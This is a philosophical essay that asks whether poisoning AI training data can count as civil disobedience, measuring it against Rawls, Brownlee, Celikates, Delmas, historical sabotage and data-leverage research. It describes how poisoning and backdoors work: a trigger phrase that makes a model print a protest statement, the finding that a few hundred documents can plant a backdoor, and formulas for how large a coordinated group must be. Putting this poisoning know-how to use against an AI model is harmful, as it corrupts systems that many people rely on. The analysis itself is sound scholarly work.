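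Only people who want to damage a model need secrecy. Someone who just wants to keep her work out of the training data can announce the poison and still succeed, as CoProtector's designers intended with their notices. Poisoning therefore conflicts with publicity only when the poisoner hopes that a company will take the bad data without knowing.

Poisoners also have a strong personal reason to stay anonymous. Parks's penalty was $14, whereas the maximum sentence for the main computer offences in the United States, Britain and Australia can reach ten years. Some philosophers think protesters cannot reasonably be expected to accept punishment that severe. Rawls suggested instead that when the penalty for breaking a particular law is more than a person should have to accept, protesters could break a lesser one, such as a traffic or trespass law. By this reasoning, an activist who fears ten years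 in prison for poisoning should block the entrance to a data centre and give her name to the police.

Rawls called people who reject these limits militants. They believe that the majority's sense of justice is mistaken or has no effect, so they use disruption to force a change, and they may try to avoid punishment. An anonymous campaign to damage AI systems fits this description much better than it fits civil disobedience. Rawls wrote that militants' actions are "surely justified" in some circumstances, but he did not pursue the subject because it was outside the scope of his theory.

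### Three cases

Suppose a painter posts her pictures under her own name, with a notice that she has cloaked them and a statement that companies should pay artists. She meets nearly all of Rawls's conditions for civil disobedience, since her act is open and peaceful and she explains it to anyone who looks. She has something to gain from it, but so did Parks, and Rawls excluded only acts that rest entirely on self-interest. However, civil disobedience must also break the law, and she is almost certainly allowed to alter her own pictures, so she is protecting her work and making a lawful protest.

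If a government made cloaking a crime, a painter who kept posting cloaked pictures under her own name and let the police charge her would be as good an example of civil disobedience as Rosa Parks. Her disobedience would also be direct, because she would be breaking the law she opposed. Cloaking is therefore the form of poisoning that could best fit Rawls's definition, but while it remains legal it does not need to be justified as civil disobedience.

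The second case is a site owner who anonymously serves corrupted code to crawlers. It is uncertain whether this is illegal, but suppose that it is and that he would continue anyway. He may be sincere, but he still fails the tests of publicity and fidelity to law, since he conceals both the act and his name, and he makes no appeal to the majority. He would come closer to passing if he put his name on the site and explained his reasons there, but then developers could exclude the site. He therefore has to choose between civil disobedience in Rawls's sense and a reasonable chance of damaging a model.

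A Reddit user who posts a joke is even further from the definition, because someone who only wants to be funny is not protesting. A user who deliberately posts false answers to mislead AI systems may have a political purpose, but usually breaks no law. She may break the forum's rules, but that is disobedience to a company, not the state. The ease of the method, which the article emphasises, is a reason to doubt that it is civil disobedience, since people can use it without breaking the law or risking punishment.

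### Brownlee and disclosure after the act

Rawls's definition is the best known, but many philosophers now find it too narrow. Kimberley Brownlee relaxes its requirement that the act be public, which poisoners have trouble meeting. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, which Brownlee wrote alone, lists as vital features a principled outlook and the communication of both condemnation and a desire for change. According to the current version, Brownlee and several others accept that people may act secretly, and even anonymously at first, if they take responsibility afterwards. Their main example is Edward Snowden, who secretly copied documents about American surveillance programmes, then gave his name and defended what he had done.

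A poisoner could do the same by planting false material, waiting until a company had released a model trained on data from that period, and then publishing a signed list of her pages with her reasons. But companies do not reveal what they train on, so she might be confessing to something that never had any effect. A failed protest can still be civil disobedience, but her announcement would be less impressive.

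Backdoors can suit this kind of protest because they do nothing until someone uses the trigger, which helps a protester who wants to communicate. Suppose that activists managed to plant a backdoor that made a model print a statement about unpaid artists whenever someone typed an unusual phrase. They could then reveal the phrase and their names, and anyone could try it. Unlike a general decline in the model's quality, this would give the public a message, though nobody has shown that it would work in a commercial model.

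Brownlee's account fits other kinds of poisoning less well. The encyclopedia lists Brownlee among the philosophers who think that civil disobedients should try to persuade their opponents, not coerce them. A poisoner who reveals everything later, but who meant to make a company lose money until it gave in, might meet the looser test of publicity and still fail this one. Brownlee's view fits a demonstration of what poisoning can do, and perhaps a signed and limited act of damage, but not a plan to poison as much data as possible and never admit it.

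### Celikates and protest as confrontation

In an essay in Critical Legal Thinking's *Civil Disobedience* (2012), the political philosopher Robin Celikates defines civil disobedience as "an intentionally unlawful and principled collective act of protest" with the political aim of changing laws, policies or institutions. He deliberately leaves open whether it must be public, nonviolent or directed at the state, and whether protesters must accept punishment. He argues that these questions bear on whether a particular act is justified, but that their answers should not be built into the definition.

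Many more acts of poisoning could qualify under this definition. An anonymous site owner who joins others in corrupting data to force companies to treat workers differently might meet every part of it if the act is illegal. Celikates also thinks civil disobedience needs some real confrontation, such as a blockade or an occupation, because a moral appeal alone is easy to ignore.

Poisoning may still fail to meet two parts of the definition. The act must be "collective", which seems to exclude someone who poisons data alone and belongs to no campaign. It must also be a "protest". Celikates thinks that confrontation works only if it has a symbolic side, and he quotes King's description of direct action as a way to "dramatize" an issue that people would rather ignore. Poisoning that stays secret permanently cannot do this. Poison Fountain is public enough to meet this requirement, but its stated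 purpose is to damage AI systems because they threaten humanity. It would fit the definition better if it asked for a particular change and promised to stop once that change was made.

A definition this wide makes the label "civil disobedience" less of a recommendation. Celikates himself asks whether the actions of far-right groups deserve the name, given its association with struggles for emancipation. If the definition covers nearly all principled lawbreaking by groups, Tanner, Vered and Cadman can show that poisoning falls under it without doing much to show that poisoning is right.

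### Delmas and uncivil disobedience

Candice Delmas instead keeps roughly the ordinary meaning of civil disobedience and defends some acts that fall outside it. The encyclopedia uses "uncivil disobedience" for principled lawbreaking that is covert, violent, evasive or offensive. Its examples include leaks, riots, graffiti and the sabotage of logging. Delmas argued in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that such acts can sometimes be justified and even required, but that acting on principle is not enough to justify them.

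Most poisoning that is both illegal and principled is uncivil disobedience. This includes poisoning by the anonymous site owner and by an employee who secretly corrupts her company's data because she thinks its product is dangerous. Neither has to pretend to be addressing the majority, because uncivil disobedience need not communicate anything. People who drive metal spikes into trees mainly want to stop loggers from cutting the trees down, and any message is secondary. Someone who poisons data to make a model less able to replace workers is acting in much the same way.

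Tanner, Vered and Cadman could also have avoided a tension in the Monash article by relying on Delmas's approach. Crooked Timber's review of Delmas's book, *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018), points out that Rawls's account presupposes a nearly just society. If they think Australia or Britain is such a society, Rawls gives them reasons to insist that poisoners act openly. If they think companies and governments have made it seriously unjust, they have a better case for secret resistance, but Rawls's remark about stabilising a constitution no longer applies.

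Calling poisoning uncivil disobedience does not give poisoners a general defence. According to the encyclopedia, the various kinds of uncivil disobedience share only the failure to meet some test of civility, so philosophers have to assess each kind separately. A justification for leaking evidence of illegal surveillance does not carry over to corrupting a data set. Delmas (2026), in *Civil and Uncivil Disobedience*, a short book that appeared online a week after the Monash article, asks when acts of either kind can be justified. Anyone who calls poisoning uncivil disobedience has to answer that question for each form of poisoning.

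### An announced campaign with secret acts

Activists might try to combine openness with secrecy. For example, the leaders of an illustrators' union could hold a press conference, give their names, explain their complaint and announce that members will start putting poisoned pictures online the following month. They would not say which pictures were poisoned, but they would promise to end the campaign when companies agree to license pictures. The public would know who was protesting and why, but developers could not avoid the poisoned pictures simply by blocking a list of addresses.

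If the acts of the imaginary union's members were illegal, Rawls would probably not call them civil disobedience, because each member acts secretly and avoids punishment. The union's leaders might still be civil disobedients. If encouraging or organising the poisoning is also a crime, they have committed it in front of journalists and can expect the police to respond. Montgomery is a partial precedent, since the city prosecuted the people who openly organised the boycott, not the thousands who stayed off the buses.

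Celikates's definition would cover the whole campaign because the campaign is collective, unlawful and clearly a protest. Brownlee's more relaxed view of publicity would also cover the members if they came forward later. The union could make their commitment to do so credible by giving a journalist or a lawyer a sealed list of the poisoned pictures and who made them, to be opened on a fixed date. Companies could also use the list to remove the pictures after the dispute, which would limit lasting damage.

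The plan's weakness is that it looks like a threat. The leaders are telling companies that their models will be harmed unless they pay, and secrecy makes this more effective because every picture online becomes suspect. Rawls would object to that, and Brownlee might too. But unions make a similar threat whenever they announce a strike, and the leaders in this example would at least be answerable for what they had organised. Of the illegal forms of poisoning that could do real damage, this one probably has the best claim to be called civil disobedience.

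### Whether the label matters

Calling an act civil disobedience can affect how people and courts treat it. Celikates observes that governments and protesters often fight over the term because it gives protesters some of the respect people have for earlier movements. He mentions that the British government classed some animal rights activists as terrorists. Tanner, Vered and Cadman enter a similar dispute when they object to descriptions of poisoners as "cyber criminals".

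The label may also affect punishment. Civil disobedience is not itself a crime or a defence, and courts convict protesters of ordinary offences such as trespass. But the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought the state had a special responsibility to be lenient, where it could, with people who commit civil disobedience, and Brownlee has argued that they have a moral right not to be punished, according to the Diversity Reading List's *Conscience and Conviction*. Others reply that officials who try to excuse justified lawbreaking will sometimes excuse the wrong people. An anonymous poisoner has the weakest claim to leniency, because these arguments mostly concern people who have explained themselves in public.

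Whether poisoning counts as civil disobedience does not determine whether it is right. An act can be civil disobedience and still be wrong, for instance if the protester has misjudged the injustice. It can also fall outside the definition and be justified, as both Rawls and Delmas accept. Tanner, Vered and Cadman could therefore drop the term and keep most of their conclusion by claiming only that poisoning is sometimes a justified form of principled lawbreaking. They would lose the association with Parks and have to say much more about what justifies poisoning.

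Openness is also useful even if the definition of civil disobedience does not require it. Rawls valued it because it helps show that a protester is sincere. A false page planted by an activist may look exactly like one planted by a propaganda network or a company that wants to harm a competitor. If nobody claims the page, people outside the campaign cannot check whether its author acted on principle, and nobody can ask that author to stop or help repair the damage.

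## Sabotage, data strikes and online disobedience

The article that Stuff republished compares data poisoning to Rosa Parks's protest and to workers' sabotage, such as putting salt in hotel sugar bowls and breaking farm machinery. Parks drew attention to an injustice, whereas sabotage costs an employer money even if it persuades nobody. The secrecy that keeps most poisoning from being civil disobedience in Rawls's sense is therefore less of a problem for the comparison with sabotage. However, sabotage requires the employer to notice the damage and know how to end it.

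### Salt in the sugar bowls

The salt example probably goes back to the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), a radical American union that supported strikes by New York hotel workers in 1912 and 1913. According to Richman's *Sabotage as a Tool of Solidarity*, strikers at rallies in 1912 joked about replacing sugar with salt and water with vinegar. In January 1913, striking waiters cleared hotel dining rooms by throwing handfuls of asafoetida, a foul-smelling spice. A story from the 1920s by the veteran activist Sam Dolgoff, which the IWW has put online, is an even closer match. In it, union members took jobs as strikebreakers at a restaurant whose staff had walked out, then packed the sugar dispensers with salt and fried the hamburgers in fish oil. The owner fired them after lunch and the strikers returned.

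Elizabeth Gurley Flynn's *Sabotage* (1916), a pamphlet by one of the leaders of the 1913 strike, explains the thinking behind such acts. Flynn defined sabotage as "the withdrawal of efficiency". Workers could slow down, spoil the goods or give poor service to attack the employer's profit and force him to make a concession. She thought appeals to an employer's sympathy or sense of justice were useless. She wrote that a worker who told his boss that justice entitled him to half of what he produced would end up in a lunatic asylum, but a union that could stop production would get an answer.

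Flynn also refused to defend sabotage on moral grounds, because she thought workers' need for it was justification enough. Tanner, Vered and Cadman do make a moral defense of poisoning, saying it could align with principles of justice. They can reasonably cite both Parks and the hotel workers as people who resisted unfair treatment, but Flynn's case for sabotage does not support their moral argument.

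In Flynn's own salt example, a cook throws half a pound of it into a hotel's soup. She had heard that hotel kitchens kept cauldrons of soup going for months without cleaning them, and she argued that diners would be better off with the salt because they would send the soup back. In another example, a dairy sells milk that is already half water, and its drivers add more until customers refuse to drink it. In both cases the worker makes a bad product so much worse that nobody consumes it. A poisoned model is more likely to give wrong answers that look normal, so its users may not reject them and the company may lose no money.

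Critics told Flynn that sabotage was sneaky. She replied that the boss might not read about it in the newspapers but would find out very quickly. An AI company might never find out that its data had been poisoned. TechRadar compares data poisoning to slipping salt into someone's coffee, but points out that the poison is harder to deliver because developers filter their data before training a model on it.

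Flynn's main evidence that sabotage worked was a story about the Hotel McAlpin. After the strike had failed, she wrote, the head waiter offered the staff the hours and wages they wanted if they would stop spoiling the food. Flynn was defending a tactic that her union had promoted. Any gains the staff made were also brief. Woodall (2018) recounts in *From “Servant” to “Hotel Worker”* that the hotel workers' union had collapsed by the end of 1913 and the workers had lost what they had won.

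Talk of sabotage may also have cost the strikers public support. Joseph Ettor, another IWW leader, told a crowd that if they had to go back to work on bad terms, they should make it unsafe for capitalists to eat food prepared by union members. Newspapers treated this as a threat to diners' lives. Ettor denied having said it, but Richman writes that the strike quickly lost its middle-class sympathisers. Some of the historians Woodall discusses blame the defeat partly on such rhetoric. Woodall finds the word "failure" too dismissive, since veterans of the strike went on to organise later unions. Activists who advertise their work as "poison" similarly risk losing public support, even if they mean no harm to users.

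### Farm workers who broke machines

Tanner, Vered and Cadman do not say which farm workers they have in mind. They may be thinking of the IWW, whose newspaper in 1910 described how farm machinery "breaks down, nobody to blame, everybody innocent" (quoted by Richman). The most famous case is the Swing riots of 1830, when labourers across southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines. Griffin (2009), in *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing*, calls the riots the biggest single episode of machine-breaking in British history.

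Threshing, or beating grain from the stalks, had been one of the labourers' main jobs in autumn and winter. Threshing machines took that work away when wages were low and two harvests had been poor. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared where the machines were used with where riots broke out, and concluded that the machines were an important cause of the unrest. There was less rioting where people could find other work.

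The protesters combined open and hidden methods. They marched for higher wages and better poor relief, but they also set fire to farms at night and sent threatening letters signed "Swing", after a fictitious Captain Swing. According to *What caused the ‘Swing Riots’ in the 1830s*, from Britain's National Archives, the name frightened landowners and protected the senders from discovery. The letters made clear demands, usually that the farmer raise wages, or at least not cut them, and stop using his threshing machine.

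Historians call this kind of pressure "collective bargaining by riot", a phrase that Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France* credits to Eric Hobsbawm. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* applies it to the Luddites, who broke machines in the 1810s, when a ban on trade unions left workers no legal way to negotiate. The Swing protesters could bargain without a leader because each demand was local. A farmer knew what he had to do, and the labourers who had threatened him could see whether the machine was still running. Someone who posts corrupted text online hoping to prevent mass unemployment has no similar way to tell whether a company has complied.

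The government responded by executing 19 people, transporting 505 to Australia and imprisoning 644. The National Archives concludes that the labourers gained little. The riots may, however, have slowed the spread of the machines. According to the summary of a 2017 version of Caprettini and Voth's study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. This finding is weak evidence that sabotage can delay a technology, because it does not appear in the summary of the published version.

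The resistance continued after the trials. Griffin found that between Christmas 1830 and the end of 1831, arson in the south-east was nearly eleven times as common as earlier historians had thought. The County Fire Office, an insurance company, told the Home Secretary that it had tried to discourage newspapers from mentioning such fires often, in case others copied them.

### Resistance that makes no public claim

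In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), the political scientist James C. Scott studied how poor people in a Malaysian rice-growing village resisted without announcing it. Combine harvesters had recently taken over much of the paid work they depended on. At night some people put sand in the machines' fuel tanks or damaged their engines, and nobody admitted to it. More often, poor villagers worked slowly, stole small amounts of rice or pretended not to understand instructions. They usually remained polite in front of their richer neighbours.

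Scott called this everyday resistance. It needs little planning, avoids open confrontation, and suits people whom the authorities would punish for protesting openly. He argued that thousands of small acts could together defeat a policy, even if nobody involved made a speech or joined a movement. On this view, an act can have political meaning without a public claim.

Scott's account fits the person who quietly poisons data better than Rawls's does, with two important differences. The villagers benefited immediately, because they could eat the rice they stole, and breaking a harvester might leave a field for people to cut by hand. Poisoning a general model brings the poisoner no such benefit, though a tool like Silverer may. The villagers also had few safe alternatives, whereas most people who could poison data in Australia or Britain can vote, campaign and join a union. Fear of punishment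 is a weaker excuse for secrecy when lawful protest is available. Small acts also add up only if many people perform them, and so far few people seem to have poisoned data.

### Data leverage

Hotel workers could withdraw their efficiency because the hotel depended on their work. Most poisoners do not work for an AI company, but the company may still depend on what they write, draw and click. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) built a theory on this dependence, drawing on economists who regard producing data as a kind of labour. They define data leverage as the power people have because computing technologies rely on human-generated data. A group uses it by harming a company's technology or helping a competitor's, or by threatening to do either.

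They describe three ways to use it:

- In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data so that a company has less to train on. They might leave a platform, block trackers or stop writing reviews.
- In data poisoning, people contribute data meant to make the technology perform badly. Someone who hates pop music might leave a pop playlist running in an empty room to mislead the service's recommendations.
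- In "conscious data contribution", people give their data to a competitor they prefer, for example by switching to another search engine.

A data strike is the easiest of these to defend because it requires no deception. But additional data improves a model less and less, so losing a few thousand users barely affects a company with billions. Deleting old data also does little unless the company retrains or discards the models trained on it. Regulators can require this, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 when it made a company delete its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

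Giving data to a competitor can work with fewer people, because a small company gains a lot from a little data. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that a fifth of a system's users could bring a competitor to about 80% of its best possible performance. But the competitor would still need money and customers to put pressure on the original company, and people who dislike AI in general may not want to help either firm.

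Poisoning might achieve more than a data strike with fewer people, but companies have a strong interest in detecting it. Vincent and colleagues point out that if a company finds and deletes the poisoned data, the effect is the same as a data strike, so even failed poisoning may deprive the company of some data.

Poisoning withholds data from a developer only when the poison takes the place of data the company wanted. If an illustrator publishes 200 pictures, all altered with Nightshade, a developer who discards them loses 200 pictures. A developer who discards 200 invented pages that a site owner served from Poison Fountain loses only the effort spent finding them. The withholding of data is therefore a good defence of artists who poison their own work, but not of people who produce material only to do damage.

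Vincent and colleagues also remark that whether people see poisoning as "political dissidence or sabotage" depends on the society and the details of the case. They present these as alternatives, whereas the Monash article compares poisoning to both. Their remark is a sensible prediction of how people will react, though it leaves open whether those reactions would be right. If a government used AI to find dissidents, many outsiders would admire someone who corrupted its data, but they would be appalled if someone did the same to a hospital's diagnostic system.

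### How large a coordinated group must be

In 2023 Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced a mathematical model of what they called algorithmic collective action. In their model, a company trains a classifier, which sorts items into categories, on data from many people. Some of those people agree to plant the same signal in their data, such as an unusual character in their CVs, and attach a label of their choice, so that the classifier learns to give that label to any CV with the signal.

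Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate the main result. If the company trains the best possible classifier for its data, the group's success rate S is at least

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × f × Δ.

Here α is the group's share of the data, and f is how often the signal appears in everyone else's data. Δ measures how strongly that other data connects the signal with a different label, from 0 (no conflict) to 1 (complete conflict).

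Suppose a recruitment site trains on a million CVs, and a group wants every CV with a certain pattern of characters to receive the label "software developer". The pattern already occurs in one CV in 1,000, and Δ is 1, the worst case. If 10,000 people join, α is 0.01 and the formula gives 1 − 99 × 0.001, so the group will succeed at least 90% of the time. If only 1,000 join, the guaranteed success rate falls to almost zero. But if they choose a pattern that occurs in one CV in 100,000, then 1,000 people are enough for a guaranteed success rate of 99%, and 100 people are enough for 90%.

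A small group can therefore succeed by choosing a signal that hardly anyone else uses. This fits the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor with an unusual trigger. Like that finding, the formula covers only one planted association and does not estimate how many people it would take to make a chatbot worse in general.

The original model assumed that everyone in the group follows the instructions. Karan and colleagues used a small language model and 20,000 training CVs to test what happens when some members make mistakes. Members were supposed to insert a particular character every 20 words. When a group made up 0.5% of the data, or about 100 CVs, mistakes in both the characters and the labels could reduce its success from nearly 100% to below 60%. A group half that size with a 10% error rate did better than the larger group with a 40% error rate. The smaller group had only about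 45 correct CVs and the larger one about 60, so the larger group's mistakes must themselves have done harm. Organisers may therefore gain more by training existing members than by recruiting new ones.

The results also depended on what members could change. Those who could alter the text but not the label needed a much larger share of the data for similar success, and the researchers tested groups of up to half the population. Most people who post online are closer to having control over only the text, since they do not control how a company labels what it collects.

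The latest work, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026), extends the guarantees to several groups acting at once and tests them on artificial data and US census data. One group's changes can strengthen or weaken another's, depending on the groups' sizes and how well their goals match. A group that knows little about the others can still calculate a minimum success rate for itself, but the guarantee is weaker. Two activist campaigns with the same general aim could therefore undermine each other if they attach different labels to similar signals.

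Battiloro and colleagues also mention research inspired by #DeclineNow, a campaign in which drivers for the delivery company DoorDash agreed to refuse badly paid orders. They wanted the company's software to learn that drivers would not accept low offers. This is probably closer to old-fashioned labour pressure than any of the article's eight examples, because the people who supplied the data also did the work, and they wanted better pay from a particular company. They did not need false data, since they really were refusing the orders.

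### Obfuscation

Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum defended a milder use of bad data in *Obfuscation* (2015). They define obfuscation as deliberately adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance. One example is AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks on every advertisement a page shows, so that advertising companies learn nothing from the clicks about what the user likes. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) gives AdNauseam as an example of data poisoning.

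Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that people often cannot refuse to be tracked without giving up services they need, and cannot find out what companies do with the data. They present obfuscation as a tool for the weaker side and draw on Scott's work. They also take seriously the objections that it is dishonest, wastes resources and pollutes data that might be useful to others. They answer the last objection by arguing that a collection of data deserves protection only if its purpose is good enough to outweigh the interests of the people it describes.

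The same defence suits Glaze and Silverer very well. Their users add misleading information to their own pictures to stop other people from exploiting them. Protection is the whole aim, so they need no demand or campaign. The defence suits false websites and Wikipedia edits badly. People who make false clicks mislead a company about themselves, and they have some claim to keep the truth private, but a false encyclopedia entry misleads everyone about something that is not the writer's secret.

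### Denial-of-service attacks as sit-ins

In a denial-of-service attack, people send a website so many requests that other visitors cannot reach it. Activists have defended some of these attacks as "virtual sit-ins". In 1998 the Electronic Disturbance Theater, a small group of artists and activists, invited people to flood Mexican government websites in support of the Zapatista rebels. The organisers used their own names and announced the protests beforehand. Their software requested pages that did not exist, such as one called "human_rights", so that the server would return an error message that "human_rights" was not found.

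German activists organised a similar protest in 2001 against the airline Lufthansa, which carried people the state was deporting. They held it on the day of the company's annual meeting and published their demand. A Frankfurt court convicted one of the organisers, but an appeal court acquitted him in 2006, ruling that the protest was an attempt to influence public opinion, not coercion by force.

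Critics of the virtual sit-ins, including Oxblood Ruffin of the hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow, answered that shutting down a website silences whoever runs it. Ruffin thought that activists who believed in free speech should not use such attacks. Another objection is that participants can hide. In December 2010, people using the name Anonymous attacked PayPal, Visa and MasterCard for refusing to process donations to WikiLeaks. Thousands of volunteers took part, but much of the traffic probably came from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that a few people controlled. A sit-in shows how many people care enough to turn up, but a botnet can fake those numbers.

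Data poisoning avoids the first objection, since it does not stop an AI company from speaking or block anyone's access to a model. The objection about hiding applies to it at least as strongly. One server can generate any number of corrupted pages, so the public can't judge how many people support the protest from the amount of poison. Poisoning is also harder to end, because poisoned pages may remain in archives for years after their author has lost interest, while a website recovers when protesters stop sending requests. An announced virtual sit-in is therefore much closer to civil disobedience than most poisoning is.

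### What poisoners would need in order to bargain

Altering one's own data to protect it is most like obfuscation. Poisoning data to make a model worse is most like sabotage, and the theory of data leverage explains where the poisoners' power comes from. Sabotage and data leverage fit this kind of poisoning better than the comparison with Parks does, because they involve pressuring a company rather than appealing to the public. But if the company has to guess what the poisoners want, or expects them to continue whatever it does, the damage gives it more reason to improve its filters than to change its conduct.

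The hotel strikers of 1913 had clear demands, including an eight-hour day, clean kitchens and an end to fines and tips, but they did not ask the hotels to recognise their union. Woodall explains that the IWW opposed labour contracts because it believed they would take away workers' right to strike. A hotel that granted every demand would still have had no promise that workers would not put salt in the sugar. New York's hotel workers finally got a union contract in 1938, through a union willing to sign one.

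A poisoning campaign would find it even harder to make such a promise. Poison on the public web can reach every developer who collects it, so a company that started paying artists would suffer as much as one that refused. Vincent and colleagues note that Wikipedia vandalism affects many technologies, including those of organisations nobody meant to target. An anonymous campaign also cannot guarantee that its members will stop.

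Vincent and colleagues suggest a partial solution, in which a group poisons some of its data and offers the "antidote" in return for a concession. The antidote could be a list of the poisoned files, like the sealed list the imaginary illustrators' union might keep. The union could give the list only to companies that sign a licence, which would reward them and keep up the pressure on the rest. The list would be most useful before training, because a company that had already trained on the files might have to retrain its model. The union would also need enough control over its members to keep the list complete and stop them adding new poison after a deal. A union with that much control could instead organise a data strike or negotiate licences for its members' work, both of which are lawful. It would have reason to consider poison mainly if companies kept taking the work without permission.

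## The alleged injustices and whether they justify poisoning

Even a union with a clear demand and disciplined members needs a grievance serious enough to justify breaking the law. Tanner, Vered and Cadman list many grievances. In the text that Stuff republished, these include privacy, copyright, unemployment, elections, child abuse and environmental damage. They do not say which of these are serious enough, or how a reader could tell. Rawls, the only philosopher they name, proposed a test that excludes several of these grievances.

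### Rawls's conditions for justified disobedience

Shortly before the remark that the article quotes, Rawls gave three conditions for justified civil disobedience:

- The injustice is substantial and clear.
- People have already made ordinary political appeals in good faith, and these have failed.
- If every group with an equally good case also broke the law, the resulting disorder would not undermine a just constitution.

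Rawls treated these conditions as presumptions, not strict rules, and added that protesters must consider possible injury to innocent people. A group that meets the conditions has a right to disobey, though using it may be unwise, for instance if it only provokes harsh retaliation.

Rawls's theory gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as voting, free speech and freedom of conscience. It also requires fair equality of opportunity, meaning that people with similar talent and motivation should have similar prospects whatever their background. Its difference principle permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Because Rawls held that civil disobedience should target clear injustices, he thought it suited serious breaches of the basic liberties and "blatant violations" of fair opportunity, but not, as a rule, breaches of the difference principle.

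Rawls's reason was that people can tell without expert knowledge when a minority is barred from voting or owning property. But whether an economic policy is fair to the worst off depends on theory, a great deal of data and "plain hunch", so reasonable people disagree, and self-interest easily distorts their judgement. He therefore thought, for example, that opponents of a tax should leave the matter to ordinary politics unless the tax is clearly designed to attack a basic liberty.

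Rawls's theory of civil disobedience does not easily support the article's argument about mass unemployment. If AI put millions of people out of work, whether that was unjust would depend on who received the gains, what support the unemployed got and what new work appeared. Rawls wanted to keep questions of this kind out of civil disobedience. He also had in mind a wrong that had continued for a long time despite political opposition, whereas the article speaks of preventing mass unemployment, which is a forecast. Protecting elections fits his theory better, since political rights are among the basic liberties, but Tanner, Vered and Cadman do not explain how making models less accurate would protect an election.

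A defender of the article could try to argue that job losses threaten fair opportunity. Sally Davies, whom the UK government appointed to promote AI in the creative industries, warns that some AI tools can do the tasks firms used to give to junior staff. Davies (2026) fears in *AI Adoption Plan* that established routes into creative work could weaken if those jobs disappear. Only people whose parents can support them through years of unpaid practice might then be able to start a career. That would be a loss of fair opportunity in Rawls's sense, but it would hardly be a blatant violation, because it would be a side effect of many firms' decisions.

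Rawls expected the condition about other groups to matter only rarely, because few groups would have an equally good case at the same time. AI may be an exception, since illustrators, translators, parents and environmentalists all have complaints against the same few companies. Too few people poison data at present to endanger any constitution, but Rawls's reasoning is still a useful check. He advised each group to presume that other groups' claims are as strong as its own. An illustrator who corrupts public web pages should therefore ask whether she would accept the same conduct from people who sincerely believe that chatbots are turning their children against their religion.

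### Less restrictive theories

Jubb (2019) notes in *Disaggregating Political Authority* that many theorists think Rawls restricted civil disobedience too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronald Dworkin agreed with Rawls that people should not use civil disobedience over matters of policy, so he found protests against nuclear weapons unjustifiable. The encyclopedia also describes Robert Goodin's reply that the line between justice and policy is flimsy and that protesters should pursue the common good, including on climate policy. If Goodin is right, AI's effects on unemployment and carbon emissions are suitable subjects for civil disobedience.

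Critics also object that Rawls's test favours protests against wrongs the majority already recognises. Abolitionists were trying to change what people regarded as just, and could not rely on principles everyone shared. People who think it is wrong to train a machine on someone's life's work without asking may be in a similar position, since nobody had to form an opinion on this until recently.

Jubb thinks a government can have a democratic mandate and still fail to protect everyone's liberties, whereas Rawls treated a political order as either nearly just or not. On Jubb's view, a government's authority may be strong in one area and weak in another. An activist could accept that Australia or Britain is broadly democratic while arguing that its government has no such authority over AI, perhaps because a few companies have had too much influence on policy. She would need evidence of that influence,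 which the article does not provide.

Delmas's theory, which defends some uncivil disobedience, probably suits secret poisoning best. But according to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks a more robust response is necessary when oppression is severe and intractable, which is still a high standard. Less restrictive theories add to the list of complaints that might justify breaking the law, but the people who break it must still show that the wrong is real and serious and that the government has a part in it.

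### Electricity and water

The article says that AI "consumes vast amounts of natural resources" but gives no figure. There is good evidence that data centres use a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that they had used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to roughly double by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and consumed about 66 billion litres of water, mostly for cooling. AI accounts for only part of these figures, which also cover data centres that store email and stream films.

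The burden of data centres is very uneven. They used more than a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. A family near a new site may face higher bills or a strained water supply, while most chatbot users live elsewhere. This unevenness is a better basis for a claim of injustice than data centres' total worldwide consumption, which many other industries exceed.

The right at stake is harder to identify. Rawls's list of basic liberties does not include cheap electricity or a stable climate. An activist could appeal instead to the interests of future generations, or to the unfairness of making local people pay for a distant company's product. Either appeal might satisfy Goodin, but both depend on the sort of calculation that Rawls distrusted, such as estimating how much electricity AI may save in other industries.

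State approval is clearest in the case of AI's use of resources. Governments grant planning permission for data centres, allow them to connect to the grid and sometimes give them tax breaks, so if this use of resources is unjust, the state has taken part in it.

### Job losses

Evidence about the whole economy was mixed in 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University studied American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to other workers. A few weeks later the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The findings are compatible, because these young workers are a small part of the workforce. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so neither study is a good guide to what employers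 will do next.

There is more evidence of harm in creative work, though most of it comes from people who already object to AI. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional artists between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. Of these, 54% said that AI had reduced their income, 75% that it had made their jobs or client base less secure, and 90% that it had reduced their opportunities to earn. One art director wrote that their employer had fired them and that it had been "a very hard pill to swallow".

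The researchers recruited mainly through online communities and warn that a survey about AI's effects on work may have attracted people with strong negative views. It probably did, since 99% of the respondents disliked generative AI. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 queer artists, of whom nine disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it. That group is far too small to represent artists either, but its mixed views suggest that the survey's near-unanimity is partly a result of who answered.

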